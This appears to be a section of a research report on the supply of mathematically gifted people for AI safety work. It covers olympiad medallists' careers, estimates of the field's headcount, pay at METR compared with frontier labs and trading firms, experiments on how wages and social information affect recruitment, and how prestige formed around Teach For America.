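Data on American contests avoid some of the difficulty of comparing countries. In *Hard Problems*, Lyu (2025) collected career data on 172 people who won awards in the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the final round from which the American IMO team is chosen, in 14 different years between 1989 and 2010. Lyu confirmed that 91 (53 percent) had a PhD in mathematics or a related field such as physics, computer science or economics. Gold medallists were significantly more likely than those with an honourable mention to earn such degrees and stay in academia.

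Lyu also reports that 42.86 percent of the award winners became professors. No whole number of people out of 172 gives this percentage, but 39 out of the 91 with PhDs does. If Lyu calculated it that way, about 23 percent of all 172 winners became professors.

The USAMO gave up to 24 awards a year in this period, or up to 336 in total. Many people won more than once, which explains some of the gap between 336 and the 172 people Lyu found. The rest of the gap, if any, would be people Lyu could not find, who are less likely to be academics.

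Lyu used an automated search to match the names of 783 award winners in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with a database of dissertations. The search found a PhD for 458 of them, or 58 percent. This method counts everyone without a match as having no PhD, so it will miss people who changed their names or whose dissertations are not in the database, although a few wrong matches may inflate the count.

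Lyu then looked for research grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large American government funder, as a sign of an academic career. About 20 percent of the Putnam winners had received one. The rate was 45 percent among the 73 people who had ever placed in the top five and 15 percent among the 494 who had only received an honourable mention. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, although Lyu concludes that there is no significant pattern by rank.

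NSF grants are a poor guide to careers outside American universities. A Putnam winner who leads a research team at a frontier lab would normally have none, and neither would a professor in Europe or a trader. The 80 percent without NSF grants may therefore include many AI researchers.

### How many medallists work at AI labs

Das's figures of 38 medallists at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic give a total of 53. That is slightly more than the 47 he found at Jane Street, his third-largest employer. With roughly 9,000 medallists traced, the share at the two labs is:

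53 / 9,000 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6 percent

This share depends on which medallists we include in the total. If nobody in the untraced half works at either lab, the share of all 18,000 medallists is about 0.3 percent. Some traced medallists, however, are still students and could not yet have joined a lab. If a third of them were students, the share of traced graduates who work at the two labs would be about 0.9 percent. Under either assumption, the two labs employ a small fraction of all living medallists from the past 25 years.

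There are other frontier labs, including Google DeepMind. Das found that 6 percent of traced medallists worked at Google, which would be about 540 people if the percentage refers to all 9,000. Some of them must work at DeepMind, but the figure does not separate AI researchers from engineers who work on search or advertising. The number of medallists who work on frontier AI could therefore be several times 53.

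It is not known how many of the 53 do safety work, but even if all of them did, they would make up only 0.6 percent of the traced medallists. As a rough illustration, a newspaper column in March 2026 put the share of staff at four leading labs who work on safety at 3.4 percent. If that share applied to the medallists, about two of the 53 would do safety work. The true number may well be higher, because lab staff include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, while medallists are more likely to be researchers or engineers.

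Safety researchers outside the labs are even harder to identify. In Das's data, a medallist at a safety non-profit would probably fall under "Other", which also includes doctors and musicians. One who studies AI safety at a university would count as an academic. Even if a hundred medallists had taken such jobs, none of the tracings would show it.

### How many people work on AI safety

The size of the AI safety field limits how many medallists could be working in it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent count, lists safety organisations and adds up estimates of their staff. It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, or 1,100 in total. (Two people who each work half-time make one full-time equivalent.) The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical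 work.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable worldwide count for 2026. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online overview of the field, gives a growth rate of 25 percent a year, which would bring the total to about 1,400 by autumn 2026. The average rate since 2022, about 40 percent a year, would bring it to about 1,500. The lower figure may be the safer estimate, because non-technical work supposedly grew fivefold in three years, and some of that increase could come from finding more existing organisations.

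The starting figure of 1,100 is uncertain. A reader who works at CFI, one of the listed organisations, commented on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that CFI's 25 full-time equivalents covered a broad range of work on AI ethics and the humanities, with perhaps a quarter of it relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. Another reader, from the research centre CHAI, said the centre's count was far too low and put its technical safety staff at about 18. This reader also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups.

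Errors of this kind partly cancel out, but the choice of which organisations to include affects the total more. The count covers organisations that explicitly describe themselves as working on AI safety. *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that "several thousand" people work on major risks from AI, including researchers at large labs and universities. So a narrow definition gives roughly 1,400 to 1,500 people in late 2026, and a broad one perhaps two or three times as many.

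A more recent figure covers the labs alone. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 3.4 percent used above comes from this count.

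Mentat notes that the column did not define a safety role. Companies also varied widely around the average. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 safety staff, while xAI had two or three. The 373 probably overlap with the worldwide count of 1,100, so adding the two figures would likely count some people twice.

### What a proper count would require

Counting the medallists who work in AI safety would first require a fixed definition of safety work. Counts of AI workers in general also lack a clear definition. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that existing measures often lump together AI-related roles that require very different skills. The report instead identifies AI development jobs specifically and estimates employment in them. For safety, someone would have to sort jobs by what people do, since a job title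 such as "research engineer" fits both capabilities and safety work.

Tracing a random sample of medallists would be more reliable than tracing whoever is easy to find, provided that researchers pursued the hard-to-find ones by contacting national olympiad committees, former teammates and the medallists themselves. But safety work is probably too rare for this to be efficient. If 0.5 percent of medallists did safety work, a sample of 2,000 would contain about ten of them, and the plausible range for the true share would be roughly 0.2 to 0.9 percent.

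A researcher could collect the names of people at safety organisations and check them against the olympiads' published lists of medallists. This would take less work, because it means checking one or two thousand people instead of tracing 18,000. People with common names would need to confirm their identity, and the labs would have to disclose who works on their safety teams. An anonymous survey asking safety staff about their contest results would avoid both problems, although medallists might be more willing to answer.

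Neither approach would show whether medallists are more or less likely than other able people to choose safety work. That requires a comparison group, such as contestants who narrowly missed a medal or students from the same university courses, with everyone's job recorded at the same age. Comparing medallists from different years at age 30 would show whether AI labs and safety organisations are hiring a growing share of them, and whether the decline in PhDs is real.

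## Pay

Yuret and Das each found roughly one in eight medallists working in finance, an industry known for high salaries. But Shu found that the strongest students graduating from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were less likely than their classmates to take finance jobs. If money draws the most able people away from science, they should have been more likely to take them.

### Grades, patents and finance jobs at MIT

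Shu matched 13,167 MIT science and engineering majors who graduated between 1994 and 2008 with US patents granted up to March 2013. About 13 percent had received at least one patent since graduating. Among people with the same major, graduation year and background, those whose grades were one standard deviation higher were 28 percent more likely to become inventors and had 40 percent more patents. Final-year grades predicted patents much better than high-school results did. This may be partly because MIT had selected its students on high-school results, among other things, so those results varied less within the group.

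Shu used survey answers from 1,411 science and engineering majors who graduated between 2006 and 2008, just before the financial crisis, to study their first jobs. About 8.8 percent went into finance. Students with grades one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points, or 44 percent, less likely to do so. Investment banking drew people with lower grades, and so did trading and quantitative analysis, which one might expect to attract stronger students, though fewer than 40 people in the sample took those quantitative jobs.

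The students with the best grades mostly went to graduate school, and many had put off choosing an employer. They were less likely than others to take a first job in a science or engineering company, and Shu could not distinguish that effect from the one for finance. So the study doesn't show that top students preferred engineering firms to trading firms.

MIT mathematics and engineering majors who later chose finance had entered with nearly the same academic record as those who chose science or engineering. By the final year, the finance group's grades were 0.63 standard deviations lower. About 60 percent of them had joined a fraternity or sorority, compared with 37 percent of the others, and they reported less progress in gaining in-depth knowledge of a field.

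Shu gives two possible explanations. Finance may pay less for specialised knowledge than science and engineering do, or finance firms may want the best specialists, who would rather do science. An employer that pays highly for specialised knowledge could attract these people if the first explanation is right, but money alone would have less effect if the second is.

Graduates tended to stay in the field they started in. Shu found 676 of the graduates on LinkedIn in August 2014, six to eight years after they left MIT. Nearly 90 percent of those who had started in science or engineering were still in those fields, and fewer than 5 percent had moved to finance. Of those who had started in finance, 61 percent had stayed.

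The first job may be the best time to influence a career, but a selection effect could produce the same figures. Someone who likes research at 22 will probably still like it at 30, whatever her first job was. Many of those who had started a PhD also had only a few years after it in which to leave. A first destination can also be a poor guide to later work. Among physics majors, 1.4 percent went straight into finance, but 9.5 percent worked there later.

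### What the 2008 crisis changed

The financial crisis is a better test of incentives because it made finance jobs scarce for reasons unrelated to the students. Only 5.3 percent of MIT's 2009 science and engineering majors took a first job in finance, 40 percent fewer than in the three previous classes. Shu asked whether students who could see this happening changed what they studied.

Among students who were in their first year at the peak of the financial crisis, the class of 2012, the share majoring in management or economics was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the class of 2008, and the share majoring in science or engineering was 3 points higher. Shu found no such change among students who were in their second or third year at the time.

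The students who switched were weaker than average. In the class of 2008, about 12 percent majored in management or economics, and their average admissions score was 0.06 standard deviations above the mean for their class. In the class of 2012, about 8 percent did, with an average of 0.26. If the missing 4 percent would have brought the average back to 0.06, their own average must have been:

(12 × 0.06 − 8 × 0.26) / 4 = −0.34

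The class of 2012 also earned better grades in science and engineering, but most of the improvement came from students in the lower half.

This is some evidence that financial incentives matter least to the best students. But it comes from one class, and the recession damaged job prospects outside finance too. About 88 percent of students already majored in science or engineering, so few were left who could switch into those fields. A student's major also doesn't determine their job. Before the crisis, nearly a quarter of MIT's mathematics majors went straight into finance.

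### Putnam winners

To see whether MIT was unusual, Shu looked up the roughly 860 people who had placed in about the top 100 of the Putnam competition, the undergraduate mathematics contest, between 1994 and 2014. Shu found the careers of 462, from 82 universities. Of these, three quarters went directly to graduate school in science or engineering, and 8 percent took a first job in finance. About a quarter had worked in finance at some point, counting internships.

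Winners who had placed in the top five were 9.5 percentage points less likely than the other winners to take a first job in finance, and 20 points more likely to be in academia or research in 2016. Harvard was the exception among the universities, as its graduates were 18 points more likely to have some experience in finance.

These figures leave out nearly half of the winners. If most of the missing winners worked in finance, the overall shares would be badly wrong. The difference between the top five and the rest would be wrong only if traders in one group were harder to find than traders in the other.

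A bigger difficulty in applying Shu's results to AI is that frontier labs pay for research ability. In the Roy model, a field that pays more for research ability draws the best researchers. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a model built on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the comparison does not show how much success matters by itself. Still, it suggests that AI companies attract the kind of people who, in Shu's data, avoided finance.

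### Do scientists accept less pay for research they like?

Scientists may give up income to do work they enjoy. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) tried to measure how much, using companies that let their researchers publish results and pursue their own questions.

Such companies might pay less, because scientists like working there, or more, because contact with outside science makes their researchers more productive and the researchers get a share of the gain. Stern's wage equation includes both effects:

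w = β₀γ + γ(φβ − α)S

Here w is the wage and γ is the scientist's ability. S is 1 for a company that takes part in open science and 0 for one that does not. β₀ is what a unit of ability is worth to any company, β is the extra amount that unit is worth to an open company, φ is the share of that extra amount the scientist receives, and α is how much the scientist values open science. When α is larger than φβ, an open company pays the same person less than a closed one does.

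Comparing salaries across people would hide this because people differ in ability, so Stern compared different offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists with PhDs looking for permanent jobs in the late 1990s. His sample included 66 people with 166 research offers between them, and the average salary offered was a little over $60,000.

Stern found that companies that were more open offered the same person lower salaries. The result held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person. Schneier and Sanders estimate that industry research jobs pay roughly 20 percent less if they allow publication.

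Stern's well-known result comes from a small sample. Stern had usable salary data for 123 offers, and more than nine in ten offers allowed publication, so the estimate for publishing depends on about a dozen that did not. Stern also used other measures of openness, such as whether a researcher could continue earlier projects. People with several offers may be more capable than average, and a start-up can offer shares to make up for a low salary, although Stern controlled for whether an offer included stock options.

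Later studies suggest that the average hides large differences. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need at companies that differed only in their rules on publishing. Some cared little about publishing, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists wanted more money to give it up, which makes hiring the best more expensive for a secretive employer. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), a survey of more than 1,900 PhD candidates, likewise found that some were unwilling to give up publishing. These are stated preferences, and people may bargain differently over a real offer.

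Differences between people also explain much of why scientists earn less in universities than in industry. According to *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016), the gap shrinks from 28 to 13 percent after accounting for personal characteristics and for who chooses which sector. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary and had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia.

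Scientists sometimes accept less money within industry too. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes a survey that followed more than 2,000 science and engineering PhDs for nearly a decade. In that survey, able graduates in start-ups earned roughly 20 percent less than their peers in established firms.

These studies make it plausible that a safety organisation could hire good researchers for less than a frontier lab pays, especially if it lets them publish. It is less clear how long they would stay. Sauermann and Roach point out that scientists who publish mainly to build a reputation may later ask for higher pay or leave. The most direct test would be to repeat Stern's comparison using AI researchers who hold offers from both a lab and a safety organisation, but nobody seems to have done this.

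### Extra pay for work that seems wrong

People may also want extra money to do work they think is harmful. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank reported that most of the Cornell students he surveyed would want thousands of dollars a year more to write advertisements for a cigarette brand than for the American Cancer Society. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Schneider, Brun and Weber found in Swiss labour-market data that jobs people considered immoral paid more. Such jobs could differ from others in many ways, so they also ran a laboratory experiment, in which immoral work again paid more.

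They also found that the people who minded immoral acts least were the most likely to do the work. A premium therefore changes who does a job as well as what it costs. If more engineers came to think capabilities work was wrong, frontier labs would have to pay more for it, and the people with the fewest objections would take it. Safety might suffer if the cautious people left. But many people at frontier labs think their work is good for the world, and they would need no such premium. Competition for scarce skills would raise pay anyway, so high salaries at the labs are not evidence that their staff feel guilty.

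### What employers paid in 2025 and 2026

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests whether frontier models could be dangerous, is among the best-paying safety organisations outside the labs. In its main listing for researchers, METR (2026) advertised a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 and was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional people. It offered up to $428,581 for an engineer to run its cloud systems.

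METR's advertised pay rose quickly. In 2024, it advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for research scientists and $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers. By late 2025, its listing for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered $250,000 to $450,000, with a $21,000 bonus for anyone who referred a successful candidate.

The table compares pay at METR with pay for some safety jobs at large companies. The company figures come from Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian technology news site, and are the most each company would pay for that job.

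| Employer | Job | Highest advertised pay | Extras listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Researcher or research engineer | $503,116, or more for exceptional people | Benefits, no shares |
| OpenAI | Data scientist on a safety team | $325,000 | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Analyst who enforces safety rules | $285,000 | Not stated |
| Google | Strategist for child and family safety policy | $239,000 | Bonus of up to 20 percent, shares |
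| Meta | Programme manager on an integrity team | $209,000 | Bonus, shares |

METR, the non-profit, pays the most here because it wants people who could do machine-learning research at a frontier lab, while some of the company jobs involve content rules and compliance. LinkedIn counts those content and compliance roles as AI safety, so the 91 percent growth in vacancies it reported over a year is weak evidence of demand for research on catastrophic risk.

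For comparable research jobs, the difference in base salary seems small. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". But the labs can add shares, which can be worth far more than the salary. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year.

A few people receive much more. Schneier and Sanders mention that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, more than 120 times the top of METR's advertised range. Such offers don't show what most researchers earn, but they may go to exactly the people this report is about.

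Trading firms are harder to compare because so much of their pay comes as bonuses. In 2025, Jane Street advertised a base salary of about $300,000 for traders hired straight from university. A new graduate there could therefore earn, before any bonus, a salary near the bottom of METR's current range, in a job that requires no research record.

Pay is lower but still high outside the United States. In Israel, companies offer sought-after AI researchers 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). Globes adds that candidates often choose jobs based on the problems, colleagues and computing power on offer. SSI, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's company, reportedly recruited through personal contacts. One of its first hires in Israel had come first three times in an international student mathematics competition.

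### How shares change the choice

A compensating differential, the extra pay that would make someone indifferent between two jobs, is harder to work out when part of the pay is uncertain. Suppose a safety non-profit offers Clara $400,000 a year. A frontier lab offers her the same salary for capabilities work, plus shares that are equally likely to bring her $600,000 a year or nothing. Clara prefers safety work and would need a guaranteed $650,000 a year at the lab to be just as happy there, so her compensating differential is $250,000 a year.

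The shares are worth $300,000 a year on average, so the lab's offer averages $700,000, which is more than she needs. But Clara dislikes risk. Suppose her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Ignoring tax, the certain income that she would like as much as the lab's offer is:

√(400,000 × 1,000,000) ≈ $632,000

This is less than $650,000, so she joins the non-profit. Someone who looked only at average pay would have predicted the wrong choice.

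Now suppose that she had joined the lab anyway, perhaps to learn from its researchers, and that its share price then doubled. The shares she has yet to receive would bring her either $1.2 million a year or nothing. Her job would be as good as a certain:

√(400,000 × 1,600,000) = $800,000

If her compensating differential were still $250,000, the non-profit would have to offer more than $550,000 to get her back. Her values have not changed, but she is now much more expensive to hire. A fast-growing lab can keep people this way even if they always meant to leave for safety work after a few years.

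At OpenAI's reported average, the shares would be worth five times the $300,000 in this example. Most non-profits couldn't close that gap with salary. They are more likely to attract people who care a great deal about the work, who don't believe the shares will hold their value, or who have already made enough money.

### Why METR still could not hire enough people

METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and wanted to be several times larger. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people. This account comes from 金融界's Chinese summary of the story, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

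Economists usually assume that an employer who cannot find enough staff is offering too little. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR's pay was close to the companies' but did not include shares. He thought more company employees might join if regulation gave METR a clearer role. This suggests he thought a stronger case for the work could make up for the missing shares for at least some candidates.

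METR's rising salaries do not show how much pay matters, because the labs were raising theirs at the same time. METR may have had to pay more just to stay as attractive as before. A shortage can also persist despite many applicants if few of them can run a project without supervision.

Raising salaries further would cost more than it seems. Suppose METR paid everyone $100,000 more and this brought in five extra people. The raise for the 35 existing staff would cost $3.5 million a year, or $700,000 for each additional person, on top of that person's own salary. METR could pay only new hires more, but existing staff might resent it.

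Not every new hire at METR adds a person to the field. Someone who leaves another safety group for METR may do more useful work there, but the field is no larger. Higher pay adds to the field when it attracts people from capabilities work or trading, or keeps people who would otherwise have left for those jobs. A count of METR's staff would not show how often that happens.

### Would higher pay attract the wrong people?

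Some people think a safety organisation should not try to match the labs' pay. They argue that low pay keeps out people who don't care about the mission, which matters when good work is hard to recognise. A researcher who mainly wants a high salary could produce impressive papers that do little for safety, or take what she has learned to a lab. Generous pay might even put off the most committed applicants, if it makes a charity look like an ordinary business.

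The counter-argument is that low pay also keeps out able people. Suppose people apply when the salary plus the value they place on the mission exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. At a salary of $150,000, someone who could earn $400,000 applies only if the mission is worth more than $250,000 a year to her, while someone who could earn $160,000 applies if it is worth more than $10,000. People with the best alternatives therefore need much more dedication to apply, and low pay attracts many people who are neither especially able nor especially committed. Raising the salary brings in some less dedicated people, but they may be more able, and the employer can still choose among them.

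Three field experiments on recruitment for public service tested this trade-off, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi studied the hiring of community development workers for poor areas of Mexico. The programme advertised 5,000 pesos a month at some randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 at the others. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and higher previous earnings, and they were no less motivated to serve the public. The higher wage also made people more likely to accept an offer. The results implied that a 10 percent higher wage would bring roughly 20 percent more workers. The experiment did not measure how well the recruits worked afterwards.

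In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what potential applicants heard about their likely earnings as a charity in Uganda recruited village health promoters. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and made the posts easier to fill. They also made people think the job did less for the community, and discouraged those who cared most about helping others. This mattered because the most public-spirited recruits stayed longer and performed better.

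*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) examines the Zambian government's recruitment for a new community health worker post. The posters stressed career prospects in some districts and helping the community in others. The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but this difference appeared only among the less talented, whom the selection panels mostly turned away. The people hired through the career posters were more talented and just as public-spirited. They made 29 percent more home visits, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25 percent compared with the other districts.

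The results differ partly because of what each job was and what applicants already knew about it. The Ugandan post was new, so applicants used the pay to guess what kind of work it was. Mexican applicants probably had a clearer idea of a government job, so a higher wage had less effect on what they thought its purpose was. Pay is most likely to give people the wrong idea of a job when they know little else about the employer.

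Only the Mexican experiment varied the wage itself. The Zambian posters advertised a career, and people who want to rise in the health service may care about patients in a way that people who want quick earnings do not. The average applicant in Zambia became less public-spirited, but the average recruit did not, because the panels could choose among applicants. An employer with few applicants for each post would have had to hire some of the people the panels rejected.

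As in the Zambian case, safety organisations usually have many applicants for each place, and most applicants know what the organisation is for. That weakens the case for keeping pay low as a test of commitment. But it is harder for a safety organisation to judge whether a researcher will pursue the most important problems than for a panel to judge whether a health worker is likely to visit patients. The experiments also involved modest wages in poor areas, and we don't know whether people respond the same way to a choice between $300,000 and $500,000.

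A large safety organisation could find out with a version of the Ugandan design. METR's advertised range is about $286,000 to $503,000, so it could randomly stress the lower part in some invitations to apply and the upper part in others, without misleading anyone. It could then compare the applicants' skill and their reasons for applying, and follow those it hired for a few years. Because METR hires only a handful of people a year, it would learn much more about who applies than about who does good work. A fellowship with thousands of applicants could vary the stipend it advertises and learn about both.

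## Prestige

Prestige is the esteem of people whose judgement one values, so a job can have a lot of it in one circle and none in another. The salary a safety organisation offers does not determine how an applicant's friends and former classmates will regard the job.

Prestige often rises with pay, selectivity and usefulness as a credential, but each can change on its own. Suppose Nadia, a former olympiad contestant, has an offer of $200,000 from a safety non-profit that accepts 3 percent of applicants. Her housemates work on AI and admire the non-profit, while her old teammates have never heard of it. The job's prestige for her depends on whose opinion she cares about, but its pay and acceptance rate do not. If the non-profit raised the offer to $250,000, neither group would necessarily think more of her. If wider advertising doubled applications, the acceptance rate would fall to 1.5 percent,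 but friends who never saw the figure would not change their minds. If trading firms began to treat the job as proof of research skill, it would become a better credential, but housemates who suspected that she planned to leave might think less of her.

In the simple model of career choice, prestige is part of the "everything else" that people weigh against pay. An employer can decide alone to raise salaries, but its prestige depends on what other people think.

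### How students learn which jobs to admire

*Career Funneling* (Binder, Davis and Bloom, 2016) draws on interviews conducted in 2013 and 2014 with 27 people from Harvard and 29 from Stanford, all current students or graduates of the previous three years, about how they chose careers. Only two had known much about finance when they arrived at university, and both had parents who worked on Wall Street. None had known what management consulting was. Yet nearly half of the Harvard graduates who entered the workforce in 2014 went into finance, consulting or technology.

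The interviewees mostly learned about these jobs from campus recruiting and each other. At Stanford, one consulting firm held an information session on the first day of classes, and the career centre sold employers "gold, silver, and platinum" levels of access to students. Technology companies paid to recruit through the computer science department, which led to about ten information sessions a week in the autumn. Many students had spent their lives winning structured competitions, and they treated the application season as another one. A Harvard graduate who had planned to work in government described a "stampede" to apply, and said he joined it without consciously deciding to go into banking.

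Students then used the heavily recruited jobs as a standard for judging the rest. Jobs seemed ordinary if employers did not recruit for them on campus or if they did not seem to need an elite education. One Stanford graduate cared deeply about equality in education but gave up on a teaching credential because she felt that "You can't just be a teacher" after Stanford. She planned instead to get a master's degree and work for a foundation or manage a group of schools.

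These interviews are better evidence of how students talk about their choices than of what caused those choices. Binder and colleagues first looked for interviewees in student clubs for business, consulting and law, and 31 of the 56 were considering finance or consulting. They argue that this causes no serious bias because nearly everyone at such universities joins some organisation, but members of an investment club are probably more open to banking than members of a choir. The firms that recruited hardest also paid well and promised training and security, which many interviewees wanted. Without a similar campus where these firms did not recruit, we can't tell how much the recruiting itself affected students' choices.

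The study shows that which jobs are prestigious changes over time. Interviewees said that law had lost prestige relative to technology. In the 1950s and 1960s, according to Binder and colleagues, the State Department and the CIA were among the main destinations for elite graduates. Safety organisations could therefore gain prestige without matching the pay of banks. But investment banks and consulting firms each spend hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year on recruiting at elite universities, which a small non-profit can't afford.

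### What olympiad contestants admire

Olympiad contestants have their own peer group before university, so they may arrive with firmer ideas about careers. Jung and Lee, in *What are the educational and career experiences of former Australian Olympians*, interviewed 15 Australians aged 24 to 46 who had competed at the IMO. They generally saw three kinds of career open to them: academic mathematics, industry (meaning finance or technology) and work outside mathematics. Five had become academics, five worked in technology, two worked in finance and three were doctors.

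Interest and enjoyment came first among the interviewees' reasons for their career choices. Prestige was one of several practical considerations, along with income, prospects and stability. Those who left academic mathematics mentioned doubting their ability, the years of effort it would take to succeed and feeling that they did not fit in. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how much prestige matters, and people may not like to admit that they chose a job for its status.

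Continuing in mathematics seemed so natural to many of the 15 that they hardly saw it as a decision. Safety work lacks this advantage because no school subject or contest leads straight to it. It may also not suit those who left academia, since they tended to want quick, visible results, which safety work often doesn't provide.

Status seems to have played a larger part in the American contest community. Evan Chen, who blogs about contests as vEnhance, describes how people talked about alumni of the national olympiad training camp before about 2010. They spoke as if alumni who went into mathematics research had taken the "right and virtuous path" and those who chose software or finance had defected. They implied that the smart ones did research and the others dropped out. Chen thought this was harmful, partly because people who tried research and disliked it stopped believing they were good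 at mathematics.

Chen's account is one insider's impression, but it fits Shu's finding that the highest-placed Putnam winners were the least likely to start in finance. If their friends admired research most, these winners would have lost more esteem by leaving it than weaker contestants would have. They may also simply have liked research more.

Employers can use the same attitudes to recruit. A commenter on Chen's essay who had looked into finance firms kept hearing that the main benefit was working with smart people. The commenter added that olympiad contestants respect little besides hard technical problems, which steers them away from law, medicine and public service. Chen agreed that the community undervalues other work. If so, contestants are likely to respect safety research that looks like mathematics, such as parts of interpretability, more than AI policy work, regardless of which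 does more good.

### Teach For America

Teach For America (TFA), an American non-profit, tried to make a low-paid job prestigious. It recruits graduates to teach for two years in poor areas, on roughly the same salary as other new teachers. Its founder, Wendy Kopp, wanted to change teaching's image as a "soft" career. Washington Monthly quotes her as writing that "our goal was to appear selective", and she hoped people would one day talk about TFA as they did about the Rhodes Scholarship. TFA hired final-year students to promote it on their own campuses, as an investment bank might.

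The Harvard Crimson (2003) counted 39 applicants to Teach For America from Harvard's final-year class, or about 2 percent, up from 23 the year before. By 2005, the share was 8 percent at Harvard and 12 percent at Yale (Education Week, 2005). In 2010, 293 Harvard students applied, or 17 percent of the class (Newcomer, *TFA Sees Growth in Applicant Pool*). Across the Ivy League, 12 percent of final-year students applied that year (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015, *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*).

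Part of this growth came from the recession. Burleigh (2026), in *Just like during Great Recession-era job struggle, Gen Z graduates are pouring*, cites a 40 percent jump in applications in 2009, after the financial crisis. But Harvard's share had already quadrupled between 2003 and 2005, when the economy was growing. Will (2023), in *Once a Big Player, Teach For America Tries to Regain Its Footing*, quotes a historian of education reform who thinks TFA also rose because its approach matched what most people in education then believed.

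Both routes into teaching led to similar salaries, so pay cannot explain why graduates of elite universities applied to TFA in such numbers while the Stanford graduate felt that she could not just be a teacher. Besides esteem, TFA offered a way to start teaching without a teaching degree and a credential that looked good to later employers. NEPC's *Teach For America and Teacher Ed* argues that ordinary teacher training could not match TFA's exclusiveness or its promise of a career boost. Some applicants may have wanted the credential and cared little about what their friends thought.

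### Does selectivity create status?

Kopp's strategy assumed that people admire what is hard to get. They may have good reason to, since getting into a programme that chooses well is evidence of ability. Competition can also be attractive in itself. In *TFA*, a Harvard Crimson article, Timmerman describes TFA's recruiting as appealing to both altruism and the wish to earn something competitive.

A low acceptance rate makes admission impressive only if the programme is good at picking excellent applicants. Suppose one applicant in ten is excellent. If a programme picks 3 percent of its applicants by lottery, only about one in ten of its recruits will be excellent. If excellent applicants are instead ten times as likely as the others to get in, about 53 percent of recruits will be excellent (odds of 10:9). Admission to this second programme would be impressive even if it accepted far more people.

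TFA's acceptance rate also changed little while its popularity grew rapidly. It accepted about 12.5 percent of applicants in 2003, 13 percent in 2010 and 14 percent in 2013. So something else must explain most of the rise at Harvard, and the growth of campus recruiting is a likely explanation. Selectivity may still have been necessary, because elite students might have lost interest if TFA had lowered its standards to fill the thousands of places it was adding.

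The best experimental evidence concerns the influence of other people's choices, which are closer to prestige than an acceptance rate is. In *Can Social Information Affect What Job You Choose and Keep?*, Coffman, Featherstone and Kessler (2017) added a sentence to about half of 6,685 Teach For America offer letters, chosen at random, telling applicants that more than 84 percent of those admitted the year before had decided to join. The usual letter had an acceptance rate of 77.3 percent, and the added sentence raised it by about 2 percentage points.

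In their model, a person joins if she expects a large enough share of other admitted applicants to join. On reading the sentence, she revises her belief:

new belief = β + ε(s − β)

β is the share she expected before, s is the 84 percent in the letter, and ε is the small weight she gives to the new figure. People who had not seen the sentence guessed 68 percent on average. With ε at 0.1, someone who had guessed 68 would move to 69.6, which would persuade her only if her threshold lay between the two numbers. The model therefore predicts larger effects in groups with more undecided people. The data agreed: among those who had not received their first choice of region and subject, the sentence raised acceptance by 3 to 4 points.

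The sentence changed people's beliefs while pay, selectivity and the value of the credential stayed the same. But it doesn't isolate the effect of esteem, because applicants may have thought that a job so many people accept must be a good one, regardless of what their friends would say about it.

*Liquidity Affects Job Choice* (Coffman, Conlon and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment in which some of the applicants who had asked TFA for financial help were randomly offered an extra $600 in grants or loans. The offer had little effect on most of them, but it made those in the worst financial position more likely to join. Because $600 is a tiny part of the difference between a teacher's salary and a banker's, this result doesn't show that esteem matters more than pay.

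### Is AI safety becoming prestigious?

Many safety fellowships now accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, a much lower rate than Teach For America's when it was most popular. A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of prestige by itself, because an online form takes little time to fill in. A fellowship can attract thousands of applications from people who apply everywhere, which lowers its acceptance rate even if the strongest students have never heard of it.

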